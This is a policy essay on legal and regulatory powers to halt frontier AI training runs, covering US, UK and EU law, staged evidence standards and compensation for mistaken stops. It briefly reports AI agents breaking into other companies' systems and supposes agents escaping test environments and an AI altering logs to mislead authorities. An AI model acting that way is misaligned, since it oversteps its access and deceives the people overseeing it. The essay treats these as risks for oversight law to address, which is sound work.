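A frontier training run has a known owner whom a court can order to act. But the court needs a legal wrong to base the order on, and training a large model is not in itself a legal wrong. Prosecutors could rely on hacking laws if agents in a training run were attacking hospitals, but they would have great difficulty finding a law that the developer had broken if the only concern was that the finished model might be dangerous.

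The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. This older power depends less on the developer's conduct, but whether it covers data centres is untested. An accident in a private company's training run would also hardly amount to a threat of war.

Supporters of a new law point to recent incidents. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Rep. Lieu's website, calls OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models "warning shots". A court could already handle such cases, since the agents entered other companies' systems without permission. They are less relevant to whether the government should be able to stop a run that has not harmed anyone.

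### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government can act against a finished model more quickly through export controls. In June 2026, an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos and Fable models. In a UK parliamentary debate, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, described the order as a decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5.

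Export law can restrict people by nationality because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Once the government requires a licence, the company must withhold the technology until it obtains one. A developer that does not know its users' nationalities may have to block many users whom the restriction does not cover.

The government does not need a judge's approval first, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from most of the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim, but it has less protection against a mistake than an operator would have under the enforcement part of Sobel's clause.

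The order concerned access to released models. A similar order covering an unfinished model's weights could bar a developer's foreign engineers from working on a training run. That might delay the run considerably, but American engineers could continue it. BIS can also restrict future chip supplies to a data centre abroad. Neither measure would stop a domestic run that already has its chips and staff.

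British politicians saw the order mainly as a warning about dependence on American companies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that, on the day of the Commons debate, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute predicted that such a restriction "will happen again" and called for a British model.

### What the European Commission can stop

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide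 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is doubtful whether these powers can stop a run, because the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, the Commission may learn of a run before training ends, since developers must notify it once they know that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treated the start of the main training run as the start of a model's life, and expected developers to manage systemic risks from then on.

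The Commission could argue that a pause in training is one of the risk-reduction measures it may require, at least if the developer plans to release the model in Europe. The developer would answer that the model is not yet on the market and might never be. The Commission's express powers to restrict, withdraw and recall a model support the developer's argument, since they all concern products that customers can already obtain.

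None of these powers lets the Commission order a cloud provider to suspend its customer. The act uses "provider" to mean the developer, so a company that only rents out chips is not a provider under the act. Google would be covered as the developer of Gemini, but not for renting chips to another company for a training run.

A developer could challenge a decision in the EU's General Court and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. That is reasonable protection for a dispute over a released product, but the evaluation that comes before the decision would probably take far too long for an emergency.

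| Power | Training run | Released model | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's clause (proposed) | Only as a side effect, or if the operator breaks the equipment rules | Yes, in a catastrophic emergency | Yes |
| Part 4 directions in the UK bill (before Parliament in October 2026) | Perhaps, through the data-centre operator | Perhaps, through the data-centre operator | Perhaps |
| US court order (existing) | If the run involves illegal conduct | If its use involves illegal conduct | If necessary to stop the conduct |
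| US export controls (existing) | Not directly | Yes, by restricting who has access | No, but BIS can restrict new chips |
| EU AI Act (existing) | Doubtful | Yes | No |

### How much evidence should an order need?

An authority that waits for proof may act too late, and one that acts on every suspicion will stop harmless work. The right balance depends on how long the stop lasts. In a very simple model, a stop is worth its cost if:

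p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Here p is the probability that the run will cause serious harm if it continues, H is the cost of that harm, and C is the cost of the stop. The formula assumes that stopping the run prevents the harm completely.

At the illustrative $1.44 million a day for 30,000 idle chips, a 72-hour stop costs $4.3 million. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the stop is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.4 percent. A 60-day stop costs $86 million, which raises the threshold to almost 9 percent. If the authority has to close a whole hall for 72 hours and other tenants lose $50 million, the threshold is about 5 percent.

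This supports a low standard of evidence for a short, narrow stop and a higher one for anything longer or broader. But legislators should not write the formula into law. An official who claimed that a run threatened $1 trillion of harm could use it to justify a 72-hour stop even if the probability of that harm were less than one in 200,000, and nobody can measure such probabilities. The law should instead require evidence of particular facts.

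A stop might be justified if the run's agents have broken out of their test environment, someone is copying the weights without permission, or the developer has lost control of the machines. It might also be justified if the developer's own tests have found a capability for which it had promised safeguards that do not exist. The size of the run could determine which developers the law covers, but should not by itself justify a stop. A classifier's alert should not be enough by itself either, because even an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms.

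A law could divide the decision into stages. The periods below are illustrative.

| Length of stop | Who decides | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 72 hours | A named senior official, with written technical advice | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to suspect imminent serious harm |
| Up to 14 more days | A judge, in urgent cases without hearing the developer | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a danger, and that no narrower measure would be enough |
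| Longer | A judge, after hearing the developer, the compute provider and affected tenants | The facts behind the danger are more likely than not, and the order sets conditions for restarting |

At the last stage, the authority would have to prove facts such as a breach of the test environment, but not that a catastrophe was more likely than not, since few people would want to continue a run with a 30 percent chance of causing one.

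A single official should decide at the first stage because, according to Colgan and colleagues, a shutdown can fail if nobody can agree quickly enough that an AI system is out of control. The official needs technical advice, which the AI Security Institute could give in the UK. An amendment that MPs debated in June would have required the national incident-response team to send the institute technical information about AI-related incidents within 72 hours. That would be soon enough for an inquiry but too late to inform the first order, which would already be expiring.

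If an order to stop a run expires automatically, the authority must act to keep it in force. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days at most, and within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Sobel's clause instead puts the burden on the operator, by keeping its data centre closed until it has completed the required steps. A law could combine the two by having the order expire on a fixed date unless a judge finds that the developer has not fixed the fault.

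The developer should have its own right to challenge an order in court, because the data-centre operator may have little reason to do so if its tenant still has to pay the rent. Some of the evidence may be secret, for example if an intelligence agency discovered the theft of a model. British courts can already hear such evidence in closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party's interests but can't normally discuss the evidence with that party.

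### Who should bear the cost of a mistake?

Under ordinary cloud contracts, a developer may have to pay for chips that it cannot use during a suspension. If a public authority ordered the stop by mistake, it would be fairer for the public to pay, since the public would have benefited if the suspicion had been correct. The sums are manageable, as ten mistaken 72-hour stops on clusters of 30,000 chips would cost about $43 million in idle time.

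Compensation could cover that idle time, the work lost since the last checkpoint and the expense of restarting. Lost profits from a delayed release would be much larger and very hard to estimate, so a statute might exclude or cap them. The statute could also reduce the payment if the developer contributed to the mistake, perhaps by keeping poor records or ignoring the authority's calls. A developer whose run was dangerous should receive nothing.

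Existing law would not reliably compensate a company whose run was stopped by mistake. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but temporary restrictions often do not count as takings. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A company seeking damages from the EU generally has to show a sufficiently serious breach of law, and an honest mistake in an emergency might not be one.

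A customer may sue its compute provider for obeying a stop order, and a provider that expects a lawsuit will consult its lawyers before it stops the run. The Stored Communications Act gives American providers a complete defence if they disclose records in good-faith reliance on a court order, and banks have similar protection when they report suspicious transactions. A law on emergency stops could protect compute providers in the same way if they confirm that the order is genuine and take reasonable steps to carry it out.

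The immunity should not cover carelessness, such as wiping the developer's checkpoints or disconnecting the wrong customer. It may also not hold outside the country that grants it. If a British minister orders a stop at an American company's data centre in Britain, and the customer's contract is under American law, a court in the United States would have to decide how much weight to give the British immunity.

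Other tenants need protection because data centres and clouds serve many customers. Onwurah, citing the competition authority, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft have an estimated 70 to 80 percent of the British public cloud market. Closing one of their data centres to stop a dangerous AI system might interrupt services at a hospital or tax office, causing some of the harm the order was meant to prevent.

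An order should therefore go first to the developer, then to the cloud provider, and to the data-centre operator only if neither can or will stop the run. Before any emergency, the operator could give the authority a map of which circuits supply which halls and a list of tenants that provide essential services. Shutting down only the target should be easier for training than for released models, since a frontier run often fills whole halls. If a broader shutdown is unavoidable, other tenants should be able to claim compensation on the same basis as the developer.

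### Objections to emergency powers

Careful stages and compensation will not prevent all false alarms. An authority could also receive false evidence from a company that wants to delay a competitor's model, or from an AI system that has altered the logs. Requiring sworn statements would deter the company, and an independent power meter could expose the altered logs. Even so, the authority will sometimes stop a harmless run, which is the main reason to keep the first stop short.

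Political abuse is harder to guard against. A government might call a run dangerous because it dislikes the developer, or threaten a stop to obtain something unrelated. The debates on the British bill show how quickly secrecy can weaken scrutiny. In February 2026 a minister answered "Yes" when asked whether Parliament could scrutinise national-security directions even if parts were secret. Nine days later, according to UK Parliament, he wrote that the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, except where national security made this impossible.

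Supporters of a shutdown power are also uneasy about broad ministerial discretion. A UK Parliament list of amendments shows that Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing a power for ministers to change part of the bill by regulation, after a Lords committee on delegated powers had raised it. Involving a judge early is probably the best safeguard against a dishonest order, because the minister would have to produce evidence within days. Publishing the number and length of all stops, even when the details stay secret, would also help expose a pattern.

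A shutdown system could attract attackers. In the June debate, the chair of Parliament's national-security committee recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered remote "kill switches" in hundreds of buses imported from China. An attacker who took control of a similar system for data centres could do much more damage than a single rogue model.

A minister can have the legal power to stop a training run without having a remote switch. Sobel's clause requires a secure channel between the minister and the operator, and equipment that lets the operator comply, but it does not require the minister to be able to turn off the machines directly. Staff at the data centre could receive the order, check it and carry it out from an isolated control system. This would take a few minutes longer than an automatic command and would fail if the staff refused, but a hacker who forged an order would have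 to deceive several people.

Developers might also move their runs to a country without such a power. This matters to the UK because private companies have committed £45 billion to its data centres since July 2024, according to Mondaq. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures are weak evidence about where a company would build a cluster, because it can easily postpone a release in one country. Electricity supply, chips and planning permission probably matter more to that decision than the small chance of a 72-hour stop, although a power with no time limit and no compensation might change that.

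A developer could also try to move a run after receiving an order. It could copy the checkpoint abroad in hours or less, but it would need tens of thousands of free chips there to continue. The largest developers could plausibly find them, because they rent from several suppliers in several countries. An order should therefore forbid the developer to resume from the checkpoint anywhere. A court can enforce that against a company with staff and assets in its own country, but it would need help from the government where the chips are to enforce it against a foreign developer with neither.
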